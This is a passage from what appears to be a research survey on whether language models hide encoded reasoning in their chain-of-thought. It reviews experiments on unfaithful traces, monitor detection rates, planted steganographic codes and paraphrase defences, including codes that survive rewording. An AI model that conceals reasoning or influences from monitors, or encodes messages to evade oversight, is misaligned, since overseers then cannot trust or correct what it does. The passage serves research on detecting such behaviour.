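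Their selection wasn't reliable, since the model that judged whether a trace mentioned the hint had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, avoided this problem by picking 40 traces by hand. In each one, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had given a wrong answer suggested by a hint, without mentioning the hint. They cut the trace off after each sentence, added the partial trace to the same question without the hint, and had the model finish it 100 times. The more of the trace they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no jump at any one sentence.

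The text therefore varied with the hint, and the model's later computation used that text. The ordinary meaning of the words probably explains this effect without encoded reasoning, since an argument that favours B makes any reader more likely to choose B. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many decisions about what to recall and when to reconsider. Across their traces, the word "Wait", which these models often use when they begin to reconsider, appeared 30% less often when there was a hint. The experiment doesn't exclude a code, because they moved the traces without rewording them, but the results don't require one.

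### Cues that take work to use

*When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes traces that rationalize an answer from traces that are part of computing it. If the model can reach its answer within one forward pass, the trace only has to justify the answer and can omit the real reason. If the task is too hard for one forward pass, the model has to do some of the work in the trace.

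The contrast also appears without hints. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) compared small models' immediate answers with their answers after writing a trace. The more confident Mistral-7B was in its immediate answer to a common-sense question, the more likely its trace was to support that answer. Writing a trace lowered the model's accuracy on those questions from 71.1% to 69.0% but raised its accuracy on algebra problems from 21.7% to 34.3%.

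Emmons and colleagues tested the distinction on Gemini models with science questions. A simple hint stated a wrong answer in the metadata, while a complex hint gave a rule that the model had to use to calculate the wrong answer. The models followed simple hints at well above the baseline rate and often left them out of the trace. They followed complex hints at close to the baseline rate, and when they did, the trace often mentioned the hint.

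Dhoot and colleagues repeated this on eleven models from six families. They measured how often each model followed a hint without acknowledging it, minus how often it chose the same option with no hint. For simple hints, this difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it was close to zero in most models and 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often but almost always disclosed them.

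A model that can't use a complex hint without writing out the calculation could still write it in code. Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether a monitor could decode what the models wrote. Still, a model that could write in code, and did so here, should have kept following complex hints without visibly acknowledging them, and most models didn't. Qwen3.5-122B was the clearest exception, with an excess of 17 points, but it had received a different kind of complex hint. Attributing that excess to a code would require Qwen's own no-CoT baseline, since most of the eleven models needed a trace for multi-digit multiplication but Opus 4.8 hardly did.

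*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (METR, 2025) comes closer to a test for encoded reasoning. It used competition-style maths problems with whole-number answers, which are hard to guess, and included only those that a model had failed in all ten unaided attempts. METR then gave the model one of 131 clues. Some stated the answer, and others required a calculation, such as the length of a phrase plus 4,002. METR also measured how often each model could solve the clue alone when it had to answer immediately. If a model couldn't solve the problem unaided, or solve the clue without writing out its reasoning, but still gave the right answer, the trace very probably contained work on the clue in some form.

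METR examined 21,272 such runs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B. Only three plausibly lacked both the steps of decoding the clue and any mention of using it, and even in those, METR couldn't rule out that the model had solved the original problem. If the models had been encoding their work on the clues, many more runs should have lacked both.

METR's criterion is lenient about honesty. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 * 2" and the model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. METR accepts this trace because the calculation is visible, even though its stated source is false. When METR required the trace to acknowledge the clue, the models weren't reliably faithful even on hard clues. The experiment therefore measures whether the work was legible more than whether the models admitted using a clue, and legibility is what matters for detecting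 a code.

The setting was artificial, since METR told the models to use the clues and kept only clues the models could decode reliably. METR also gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem and the trace but not the clue, and asked whether the solver had used one. The detector correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. The runs without clues involved easier problems and different prompts, which may have made the two groups easier to tell apart.

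Detection is much worse when the cue is a passing remark. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) gave seven reasoning models everyday choices, such as which airline to book, and included an irrelevant detail that counted against the option the model would otherwise have chosen. A monitor given the detail to look for recognized its influence in 12% of the cases where the choice changed. They then split the detail into a chain of facts scattered through the prompt, and checked that models needed written reasoning to connect them. For example, the airline operates under another company's licence, that company uses a contractor, and the contractor was fined for withholding pay. Detection rose to 51% in this version.

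So necessity helped, but the monitor still missed about half the cases. These misses don't suggest a code either. A trace could openly work out which airline has the bad contractor and then justify the choice by price. A model might also react to an unpleasant fact near an airline's name without following the whole chain. For the Claude models, the monitor saw only summaries of the traces.

### Whether following a hint is reasoning at all

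Copying a letter from the prompt arguably isn't reasoning, so a trace that leaves it out hides no reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava similarly argue that any account in words has to compress what the network did, so an omission may make the account incomplete without making it false. They sampled many traces for each question and estimated the chance that at least one would mention the hint. With sixteen samples, the chance for the professor hint rose to nearly 90% in one small Gemma model but stayed below 50% in the two Llama models. More samples made little difference for the metadata and black-square hints. This measure is generous because a monitor usually has only the trace that came with the answer.

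The objection is right about the word "reasoning", and it is a good reason not to cite these experiments as evidence of encoded thought. But an influence that takes no work to compute can still matter a great deal. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for factors that change a model's decisions without appearing in its traces. Across seven models and three decision tasks, the search found effects of gender, race, Spanish fluency and writing formality. METR also concedes that traces may reveal nothing about simple behaviour of this kind, such as taking a protected characteristic into account when reviewing a CV.

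Instructions meant to reduce bias can make the omission worse. When Duzan and Cooper Stickland added system prompts like those a developer might use to keep a model focused on relevant factors, irrelevant details still changed the model's choices, but detection fell from 16% to as low as 5%. Searching such traces for a code is unlikely to help. The automated search finds these biases by changing one detail of the input at a time and comparing the decisions, which works even when the trace shows no sign of the influence.

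## Experiments that remove, swap or corrupt the trace

The hint experiments left the trace as the model wrote it. To find out whether the answer depends on the trace, researchers have to interfere with it. They can cut it short, replace it with filler, place it under a different question, or change one value in it. The table lists these tests from least to most precise, on the assumption that the trace doesn't state the final answer outright.

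| Intervention | Unverbalized reasoning predicts | Rationalization predicts | Encoded reasoning predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace short | Same answer, unless the model was still using the later positions | Same answer at any cut | Different answer if the cut removes code the model needs |
| Replace it with filler of equal length | Accuracy survives | Accuracy survives | Accuracy falls |
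| Place it under a different question | Answer fits the new question | Answer fits the new question | Answer fits the old question |
| Corrupt one value | Later values stay correct | Later values stay correct | Later values follow the error |

Experiments that remove, swap or corrupt the trace can't distinguish encoded reasoning from a plain trace that the model uses, so researchers have to read the trace for its ordinary meaning first.

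### The 2023 experiments

Most later work borrows its tests from Lanham and colleagues. They sampled 100 traces per question, averaging four sentences each, which is short by current standards. They cut each trace before the first sentence and after every sentence, and asked the model for its answer at each point. They then plotted the share of these answers that matched the final answer, as a function of how much of the trace they had kept, and measured the area above the curve, which is zero if cutting the trace never changes the answer.

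In another test, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. The rewritten sentence contained a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time. The scoring was the same as in the previous test.

| Task | Area, trace cut short | Area, mistake added | Accuracy gain from the trace (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 |
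| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 4.4 |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 2.7 |
| School science, harder (ARC Challenge) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 2.3 |
| School science, easier (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

The trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on the three science sets and more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems. The logic questions were unusual because the trace often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy. A trace can therefore influence the answer without making it much more accurate, and measuring only accuracy would miss that influence.

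The filler test replaced the trace with a row of ellipses, ranging from zero to the length of the longest trace for the question. Accuracy didn't rise on any task, and it fell slightly on two. In the paraphrase test, a model that couldn't see the question reworded the beginning of the trace, and accuracy stayed about the same. Only the beginning was reworded because the last sentences nearly always state the answer.

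They also found that on seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, models were more likely to give the same answer with and without a trace when they were larger or the sums were easier. These results fit the idea of latent reach.

Lanham and colleagues had no separate way to observe what the model was doing internally, so they couldn't tell how much weight to give each test. Researchers still use all four. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), for example, applies them to compare how far models depend on their traces in different languages. The filler result has not held for newer models, and rewording the trace now lowers some reasoning models' accuracy. The truncation result has held up well, since the effect of cutting the trace short still varies enormously between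 tasks.

### Cutting the trace short

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted open-weight models after every sentence and made them answer. On 98% of problems that required choosing a software tool, Qwen3-4B gave the same answer at every interruption, including the one before it had written anything. The figure was 59% for multiple-choice questions and 19% for maths problems with numeric answers. The paper's headline result, that the model changes its answer on only 32% of queries, is an average over these very different tasks, and adding more tool-selection problems would lower it.

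Models also write a great deal after their answer has stopped changing. On three harder benchmarks, including graduate-level science and competition maths, Datta and colleagues found that 32% to 67% of the reasoning tokens came after the last change. *Concise-9B* (2026) reports a similar pattern from asking for an answer every 2,048 tokens. About two thirds of the thinking in traces that ended correctly came after the answer had settled, as did 59% in traces that ended wrongly, where the model kept checking a mistaken answer without changing it. Cutting more of the trace does lower accuracy, though. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), the first half of a trace was enough to recover about three quarters of the answers the models had originally got right.

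It would be easy to conclude that the models knew these answers all along and wrote the traces for show. But a model might also work out the answer in plain words in the first third of the trace and spend the rest checking it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, separated these cases by checking whether the correct answer already appeared in the part they had kept. If *a*(*r*) is the accuracy when the model sees a fraction *r* of its trace, and *g*(*r*) is the share of those correct answers already visible in the text, their score is

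∫ *a*(*r*) (1 − *g*(*r*)) d*r*, with *r* running from 0 to 1.

A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.53 on grade-school maths in English and 0.06 on problems from AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. On the easier set, the model could often give answers it hadn't yet written, but it hardly ever could on the harder one. Even the higher score probably overstates how much of the reasoning was unverbalized, because an answer counts as missing from the trace when the trace contains every step except the last addition.

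Difficulty had much the same effect on far larger models. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) interrupted the full DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B partway through their reasoning and had them answer. Another model read the same partial traces and judged whether the text had reached an answer. On MMLU questions, which mostly need recall, the interrupted models were accurate from the beginning, but the reader couldn't identify the answer until later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the interrupted models and the reader both started near chance and improved together, especially for DeepSeek-R1.

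In the MMLU experiment, the model had the answer before it wrote the trace. Given a partial trace, the model can answer and a reader of the same words can't, which people mistake for evidence of a code. But this difference was already present at the start, when there was hardly any text to contain one.

Cutting the trace short must also stop the model from reasoning in writing. Researchers usually insert the marker that ends the model's thinking and treat the text that follows as its answer. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *&lt;/think&gt; Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, found that models sometimes continue reasoning in the answer, and that they write more of this reasoning when more of the trace is removed. A researcher who records only the final answer would then mistake this written reasoning for unverbalized reasoning. Datta and colleagues avoided most of this problem on multiple-choice questions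 by supplying the start of the answer and recording the most probable option.

Text after the answer has settled isn't needed to reach it, whether that text is plain or coded. If cutting earlier text changes the answer, the cut could have removed plain reasoning, coded reasoning, or just token positions the model was using for computation.

### Filler in place of the trace

Cutting a trace removes both its words and the token positions they occupied. Filler of the same length restores the positions, so researchers can compare a model's accuracy when it answers immediately, after filler, and after the trace itself. The difference between the first two accuracies comes from the added positions or another effect of the filler, and the difference between the last two comes from the words.

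On the algebra problems that Lanham and colleagues tested, filler did not improve accuracy, so the trace's entire 15-point gain came from its words. Pfau and colleagues warned in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that the failure of models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 to use filler might not extend to larger models. It did not extend to Claude Opus 4.5. Ryan Greenblatt reported in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* that filler raised that model's accuracy from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition problems.

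Some versions of the test remove the trace's token positions along with its words. Zaman and Srivastava replace the whole trace with a single set of three dots and count the trace as faithful if the answer changes. They use a single set because earlier work found repeated filler less reliable, but this eliminates nearly all the positions. A changed answer therefore doesn't show whether the model needed the words or only the computation those positions allowed.

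If replacing the trace with filler of equal length removes the gain, the words in the trace matter. They may contain a code, or ordinary reasoning that the reader has overlooked. The model may also have computed everything silently and then only copied its answer from the text.

### The old trace under a new question

In the coin example, the instructions were flip, keep, flip, flip, keep. The coin ended on tails, and the garden paragraph recorded its states as B, B, A, B, B. To test a swap, we change the third instruction to "keep", so the coin should end on heads. We then put the old paragraph under the new instructions and let the model write only its answer. If it answers tails, the text carried the coin's state to the answer. If it answers heads, the model worked out the new problem silently, without using the paragraph.

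Pasting a paragraph under new instructions isolates the text better than cutting the trace short. When we interrupt a model, the activations for the remaining text still hold anything it has silently computed about the question. After a swap, the model computes new activations at every position under the new instructions, so only the words carry over from the old problem. We can also swap a whole paragraph without knowing what any sentence in it stands for.

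The new question must have a different answer from the old one. If the answer is heads or tails, half of randomly chosen questions will have the same answer. Schulz and colleagues define the swap in an appendix but report no results from it. Their criterion is low accuracy on the new question. It would be safer to count how often the model gives the old question's answer as well, because a model merely confused by the mismatch would also do badly on the new question.

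Even a clean result is evidence about only the last step. A model could compute every state silently, record the states in the paragraph, and copy only the last one as its answer. It would also answer tails after a swap, even though it never used one sentence to work out the next.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes traces that would suit a swap test. A model trained on traces from other problems was given a puzzle that stated a count of a bass's bones, set a shark's count equal to it, and asked for the number of bones in the shark. The model's trace was about canned peas and canned broth and calculated every quantity as zero, but its answer, 11, was correct. Its trace for a second problem, about newts and skinks, also began with canned peas and broth and differed mainly in the letters used for the variables. Someone looking for a hidden code could analyze those letters, but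 it would be quicker to put the first trace under the second problem. If the model still answered correctly, it wouldn't have needed the second trace's letters.

### Changing a value

The last kind of test changes one part of the trace and examines what follows. Lanham and colleagues reasoned that if inserting a mistake changes the answer, the model is probably not ignoring its trace. With current models, it is much less safe to infer from an unchanged answer that the model ignored its trace. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted false steps, invented facts and openings of unrelated traces into the reasoning of nine open-weight models. The models nearly always recovered, often after writing something like "wait" or "let me check", and in some settings their traces grew to more than three times the usual length.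 They got the right answer by reading the mistake and correcting it in writing, so comparing only the final answers would wrongly suggest that they had ignored the trace.

A changed answer can also be misleading. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models worked solutions to grade-school maths problems and corrupted the final third of each. This lowered the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by 76 points. When the line stating the answer was removed, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points, so the model had mostly been copying that line. When the reasoning was right and only the last line was wrong, 7-billion-parameter models almost always failed, while a 32-billion-parameter model followed the wrong line about 1% of the time. The solutions came with the benchmark, so the experiment tested how models read a finished trace rather than how they write one.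 Still, anyone running a swap or corruption test should remove the stated answer first.

Researchers can learn more from these experiments by looking beyond the final answer. In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) found that an injected error shifted a small Qwen model's activations for several later steps when it affected the model's decision, but the shift soon faded when it didn't.

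### A corrupted running sum

Schulz and colleagues followed the error through the text. They had trained models to solve a hidden problem while answering an unrelated question, and to record each intermediate result in the answer using a scheme the researchers knew. One hidden problem was a running sum of nine numbers modulo 3. Here is an example with an error in the fifth total.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
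|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 5 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 10 |
| True total | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Totals that follow the error | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | **1** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose a model is writing running totals modulo 3, and we change the fifth from 0 to 1. A model that reads its own text adds the next input, 3, to 1, gets 4, and writes 1. It then adds 8 to 1, gets 9, and writes 0. Every later total is also one too high, modulo 3. A model that ignores the text adds the first six inputs, gets 27, and correctly writes 0. The two sequences differ at every position after the change, so each total the model writes is evidence of whether it used the written totals or only the inputs.

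Schulz and colleagues corrupted each of the nine positions in turn for eight trained models, sampling 20 continuations each time, or 180 per model. They also sampled 20 continuations without inserting an error. The totals in those were 81% to 100% accurate, so the models could still use the format.

Two models had learned by reinforcement learning to track a coin inside their answers to a packing puzzle. When the trace contained an error, 84% of one model's later coin values and 71% of the other's followed it, wherever the error was. The 71% is less impressive than it looks, because a coin has only two states and a model that wrote them at random would appear to follow the error half the time.

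A Qwen model trained on the running sum behaved differently depending on the position of the error.

| Position of the error | Later totals that follow it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 19% |
| 4 | 45% |
| 5 or later | 80% to 95% |

When the error came early, the model usually wrote the true totals anyway. After an error in the second total, for example, it needs to combine only the first three inputs to get the third total right, and it can then continue from that total. After an error in the fifth total, it would have to combine six inputs without help from the text, and it nearly always continued from the wrong total instead.

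The point at which the model switches from recomputing totals to reading them from the trace gives an estimate of its latent reach, the number of steps it can compute without writing them down. The model could usually recover from an error in the third total, which takes three silent additions, but it recovered from an error in the fourth, which takes four, only about half the time. Schulz and colleagues therefore put the reach at about three to four steps. Models that failed to learn the skill give a similar estimate. On the coin problem, one of them got the first state right but was near chance from the third onward, much like the frontier models on the shell game.

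The estimate applies to models that are writing about something else at the same time. Frontier models can silently track a coin for longer than that when they have nothing else to write. Schulz and colleagues suspect that composing the cover text uses capacity within each forward pass. The estimate shouldn't be applied to other models or tasks.

Two models trained on the same running sum also differed. Inkling-Small followed the error in 53% of later totals and returned to the true sequence in 24%, so it mostly read its trace. Nemotron-3-Super followed the error in 28% and returned in 43%, which Schulz and colleagues describe in their appendix as mostly recomputing. In their main text, they instead describe Nemotron as losing track and writing totals that fit neither sequence. Both descriptions are partly supported. Nemotron's results are fairly close to the even split between the three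 outcomes that random totals would produce. The number of later totals to score also falls from eight after an error in the first total to one after an error in the eighth. If the averages count every later total equally, 26 out of every 36 come after errors in the first four positions, where recomputing is easiest.

A silent shortcut is harder to find in the shell game, so every model should have read its trace. Each move only rearranges the cups, so later moves never correct an error in the ball's position. Inkling-Small followed the error in 52% of later values and returned to the truth in 20%. The figures were 39% and 18% for gpt-oss-120B, and 32% and 31% for Nemotron. All three followed late errors much more often than early ones. Schulz and colleagues had expected errors to carry forward from every position, but early ones often produced values that matched neither the true sequence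 nor the one that follows from the error. They also sometimes saw a model leave out a value and shift all the later ones, which suggests that it was working from one value to the next.

### What an edited trace can't settle

An edited trace is text the model wouldn't have written, so the model might be reacting to the strangeness of the text, particularly when the new values fit neither sequence. Sampling the same model without an error shows that it can continue a normal trace, but not that it treats an altered one the same way.

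Error injection also creates a disagreement that doesn't normally exist. In an ordinary run, the text and any silent computation give the same value, and the model may use both. The experiment shows only which one the model follows when they conflict. The two models that tracked a coin followed even the earliest errors, when counting two or three flips would have been enough to recover. They could very probably do that silently, so following an error doesn't prove that a model needed the text. For the same reason, the change from recomputing to reading measures latent reach only if the model recomputes whenever it can. Schulz and colleagues call their evidence good but not conclusive.

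Changing an encoded value is the most precise of these tests, but also the hardest to use on a code nobody has deciphered. Schulz and colleagues could change a 0 to a 1 because they had chosen the code and taught it to the model. If a model had invented its own code, a researcher wouldn't know which words to change, or whether a change had altered a value or destroyed it. Researchers can still cut the trace, replace it with filler, swap it or reword all of it without knowing the code.

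## Paraphrase experiments

Rewording a trace can destroy a code even if nobody has deciphered it. If a model stores information in its choice between equally natural wordings, another writer who rewords the trace but keeps its meaning will remove that information and leave the ordinary reasoning intact. A code is therefore more likely if accuracy falls after rewording than if it stays steady.

Suppose rewording the garden paragraph changes its sentences from B, B, A, B, B to B, A, A, B, A. A model that reads the coin's state from the last sentence will now wrongly answer heads. If the new wordings are random, it will be right half the time. A model that had written "tails" in plain words would still answer tails, and so would one that had counted the flips silently without using the paragraph.

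Lanham and colleagues reworded chain-of-thought traces in 2023, and accuracy hardly changed. The result's value as evidence about steganography depends on whether rewording destroys hidden codes, and on what else it destroys.

### How much a code can carry through rewording

Roger and Greenblatt proposed rewording as a defence against encoded reasoning. The models of the time didn't seem to use a code, so they trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to use one in which the opening sentence stood for an election year. The model's answers matched the user's politics 54% of the time with no intermediate reasoning and 80% of the time with the matching opening sentence. These are averages over six training runs. In two of the runs the model never learned to use the code accurately, although the code was a table of only 18 entries and each run had 2,000 examples. Schulz and colleagues, who define steganographic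 reasoning more narrowly, write that to their knowledge nobody had demonstrated it before them.

As a defence, a second model would reword each piece of a long trace before the first model continued from it. Roger and Greenblatt wrote their own hiding schemes, as programs that could call a language model, to find out how much hidden information could still get through. They assumed these schemes would be at least as good as any a model would learn. Each program hid a random string of bits in an answer to a user's question. GPT-3.5-Turbo reworded the answer, and a matching decoder tried to recover the string. In most experiments GPT-4 wrote the original answers, because a paraphraser as capable as the writer might recognize the code and preserve it.

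If the string has *n* bits and the decoder recovers it perfectly a fraction *f* of the time, they estimate the surviving information, in bits per answer, as

*C* = *n* − *f* log₂(1/*f*) − (1 − *f*) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − *f*))

For example, recovering a 30-bit string 5% of the time counts as about 1.2 bits. The formula counts a partly recovered string as not recovered at all, so it underestimates how much information survives, but two other estimates gave similar results.

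Rewording almost always left less than 2 bits of encoded information per answer, which Roger and Greenblatt convert to about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. One state of the coin takes one bit, so a model could record about three states in every 170 words. They conclude that this makes encoded reasoning mostly useless. That seems right for long chains of steps, but a short conclusion needs very little space. In their demonstration, the model ultimately needed only a single bit, indicating whether the user was liberal or conservative.

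The figure also depends on whether the researchers thought of good enough codes. They acknowledge that an advanced model, after a lot of reinforcement learning, might find irregularities in language that people wouldn't. The paraphraser must be weak enough to trust but capable enough to understand the text. It may detect an oddly chosen prime number in a program but be unable to supply another, or flag the order of two function calls as suspicious but be unable to tell whether it can swap them. Rewording reduced performance even on ordinary text. A model judge's preference for the answers fell by 8% on general instructions, while the loss on algebra problems was very small.

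### Training a model on reworded traces

In 2025, Fabien Roger tested whether an early checkpoint of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had learned a code during reinforcement learning. A limit on how much information a code could carry doesn't answer that question. Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* describes the experiment.

The obvious method is to reword each paragraph as the model writes it, so that the model continues from the new version. Roger tried this informally and found that the interruptions alone distracted the model. When he asked it to divide its thoughts into blocks, without rewording anything, its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell by 7%. A drop in accuracy after rewording would therefore have been hard to interpret, so he moved the rewording into training.

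Roger started with 10,000 traces in which the checkpoint had solved maths problems correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reworded them, following rules that standardized the style. It sampled its wording at random so that a given phrase wouldn't always be replaced in the same way. If a reworded trace was 25% longer or shorter than the original, Roger discarded both, which removed about a tenth of the traces. He then took the base model of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from before reinforcement learning, and trained one copy on the original traces and another on the reworded ones. Each copy then worked through MATH problems from beginning to end in the style it had learned, with 1,500 attempts scored.

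If the wording of the original traces had carried necessary steps, the second copy would have learned from traces without those steps and should have done worse. But its accuracy was very close to the first copy's. A figure Roger gave later implies a gap of about 1.4 percentage points.

Roger also trained models on empty traces and on traces that counted from 1 to 3,000, and both did badly. He estimated that written reasoning added more than 50 points. The model therefore needed a trace about the problem, but it did about as well when the trace was reworded. This comparison makes the result informative, because a model that could solve the problems silently would have done well with any trace.

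The result also held in weaker base models, although these were much less accurate overall. Rewording the traces in separate pieces made the style less consistent and lowered accuracy somewhat more, especially in small models. Deleting words at random was less informative. In one of the weaker models, deleting 5% of the words lowered accuracy slightly and deleting 20% lowered it a lot, but the drop was about the same for original and reworded traces.

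Claude 3.5 Sonnet's paraphrases sometimes changed the meaning as well. In one trace that Anthropic published, the tested model correctly works out that the cosecant of 330° is −2 and then double-checks. In the reworded version, the double-check begins with "This is wrong." Such changes did not noticeably reduce accuracy here, but on another task they could, and the drop could be mistaken for evidence of a hidden code.

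### Objections to the 2025 experiment

One commenter pointed out that rewording might translate a code without destroying it. If the paraphraser turned every wording A into C and every B into D, the garden paragraph would still contain the coin's history, and the second copy of the model could learn the new code. Roger replied that the paraphraser had standardized much of the text and varied the rest at random, so he would be very surprised if it had broken less than 20% of the code. If it broke at least 20%, the whole code would add at most about 7 points of accuracy, five times the observed gap, compared with the 50 or more added by reasoning in writing. He said a gap of about 5 points in a future model would make him very concerned.

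That calculation is rough because the 20% is a judgement from looking at examples, and multiplying by five assumes that breaking a fifth of a code removes a fifth of its benefit. A code with some redundancy could lose that much and still work perfectly. Roger also acknowledged that a small amount of visible reasoning might account for most of the 50 points.

The 10,000 traces may also be too few to teach a base model another model's code. Both copies would then lack the code and score the same even if the original model depended on it. Roger answered that, if so, the copy trained on the original traces would have scored much worse than the checkpoint that generated them. Its score was in fact close to the checkpoint's. This is convincing for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but anyone who repeats the test on a new model has to make the same comparison.

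A third commenter worried that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as a closely related model, might recognize the code and preserve it. Roger agreed that it wasn't the ideal choice, but he thought the older model was very unlikely to be able to do this. He had tried the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku but found it very hard to make it reword long texts.

The same commenter doubted that the model had any reason to learn a code for maths unless training penalized long traces. Roger said that developers could control trace length, but that his traces came from a setting that allowed a lot of text. He agreed that a tighter limit would be worth testing. He thought the results mostly ruled out the idea that even mild pressure on length would produce a lot of hidden reasoning, which some people had expected because English stores information inefficiently.

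### Accuracy can fall without a code

von Recum and colleagues reworded the traces of nine open-weight reasoning models up to a chosen point and let each model continue from there. They compared 100 reworded traces with the originals by hand to confirm that the meaning had survived. Of the seven kinds of change they made, which included false steps and random characters, rewording caused the most consistent loss of accuracy.

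A change of style explains this better than a code would. In untouched traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about what came before. In the reworded text, only about 7% did, and the models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in about 8% of the sentences they added. Seven of the nine models also wrote traces that were 22% to 62% shorter than before. The models seem to have checked their work less because the text they were continuing contained less checking.

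von Recum and colleagues also tried adding the word "Wait" after the change. When the rewording came early in the trace, this raised the share of logic problems that the models usually got right by 3 points. A word that is the same for every problem can't restore a code, so at least part of the loss probably came from the missing doubt. One could object that doubt is part of a text's meaning and that a good paraphraser should keep it. That may be so, but it shows how difficult it is to reword a trace without removing something useful.

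Different fillers affect performance differently, so wording can matter even when it carries no information about the problem. If a model does better after counting than after a list of animals, it may also do better with its own phrasing than with someone else's.

### Codes that survive rewording

Accuracy may also stay high after paraphrasing because the paraphrase didn't remove the code. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) tested this with codes they had planted, in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarize loan applications and, in a separate run, to accept or reject the applicant based on the summary. The correct decision depended on the applicant's nationality, which the summary couldn't state. The applicant's finances predicted the correct decision only about 70% of the time.

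Anwar and colleagues trained six versions of the model, each with a different code for nationality. Two codes used formatting, two used vocabulary or grammar, and two used the content of the summary, such as how favourably it presented the facts. Every version made perfect decisions from its own summaries. They then had the base model reword the summaries, with either mild instructions adapted from Roger's or aggressive ones to disrupt any possible code.

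| Where the code was | Accuracy after mild rewording | Accuracy after aggressive rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting, first code | 100% | 61% |
| Formatting, second code | 96% | 74% |
| Vocabulary | 84% | 38% |
| Grammar | 50% | 52% |
| Content, first code | 100% | 95% |
| Content, second code | 100% | 100% |

Mild rewording fully removed only the grammar code. If a researcher had trained a new model on the other reworded summaries, it would have had access to much the same code as a model trained on the originals. Both models would have done well, and the researcher would have wrongly concluded that there was no code.

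Aggressive rewording damaged the two formatting codes and the vocabulary code much more. The 38% for the vocabulary code is below chance, which suggests that the rewording partly reversed the code. A new model could learn the reversed version, as the commenter on Roger's experiment had feared.

Aggressive rewording also damaged the facts. A model judge found that the rewording degraded between 12% and 24% of the summaries, depending on the code. In one case, the rewording replaced "$11,457" with "more than $11,000". In another, it changed an annual expense to a monthly one but kept the same number, which made the expense twelve times as large. In summaries with no code, rewording reduced the share of applicants the model correctly rejected from 67% to 59%. A researcher who saw only the lower accuracy could easily mistake these errors for the loss of a code.

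Anwar and colleagues conclude that training on reworded traces is a poor way to evaluate encoded reasoning, because either result has both an innocent and a worrying explanation. They acknowledge that a code learned through reinforcement learning might be noisier than theirs and easier to destroy, and that maths traces probably offer fewer places to put one. Their experiment tested only whether a message survives rewording, not whether a model can use it to reason.

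Their conclusion seems slightly too strong. Steady accuracy after paraphrasing is still evidence that the model isn't relying on any code the paraphraser is known to break, and researchers can learn which codes it breaks by first planting some in similar traces. But this won't help with codes in the content, since a paraphraser that preserves the content preserves them too. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, found that a code at the level of ideas survived strong rewording better than one based on keywords, although a paraphraser that knew the strategy could remove much of it.

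How often the trace is reworded also matters. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) discuss a model whose trace is reworded by another model as it is written. If the rewording is infrequent, the model can work through many steps in a secret code and then state the result in plain words, which the next rewording will preserve even though it destroys the coded steps. Frequent rewording prevents this but takes more compute, because the model has to process the changed text again each time. They also consider a model that gives ordinary meanings a secret second interpretation, such as using "good" for "bad", but think a sophisticated system of this kind would be hard for a model to find by chance.

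### Comparing two readers

Anwar and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need rewording. They give the same trace to the model under suspicion and to a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code, and measure how much the trace helps each of them. Let *R*₁ and *R*₀ be the suspected model's accuracy with and without the trace, and *S*₁ and *S*₀ the trusted model's. Both models have to answer immediately. The difference, which they call the steganographic gap, is

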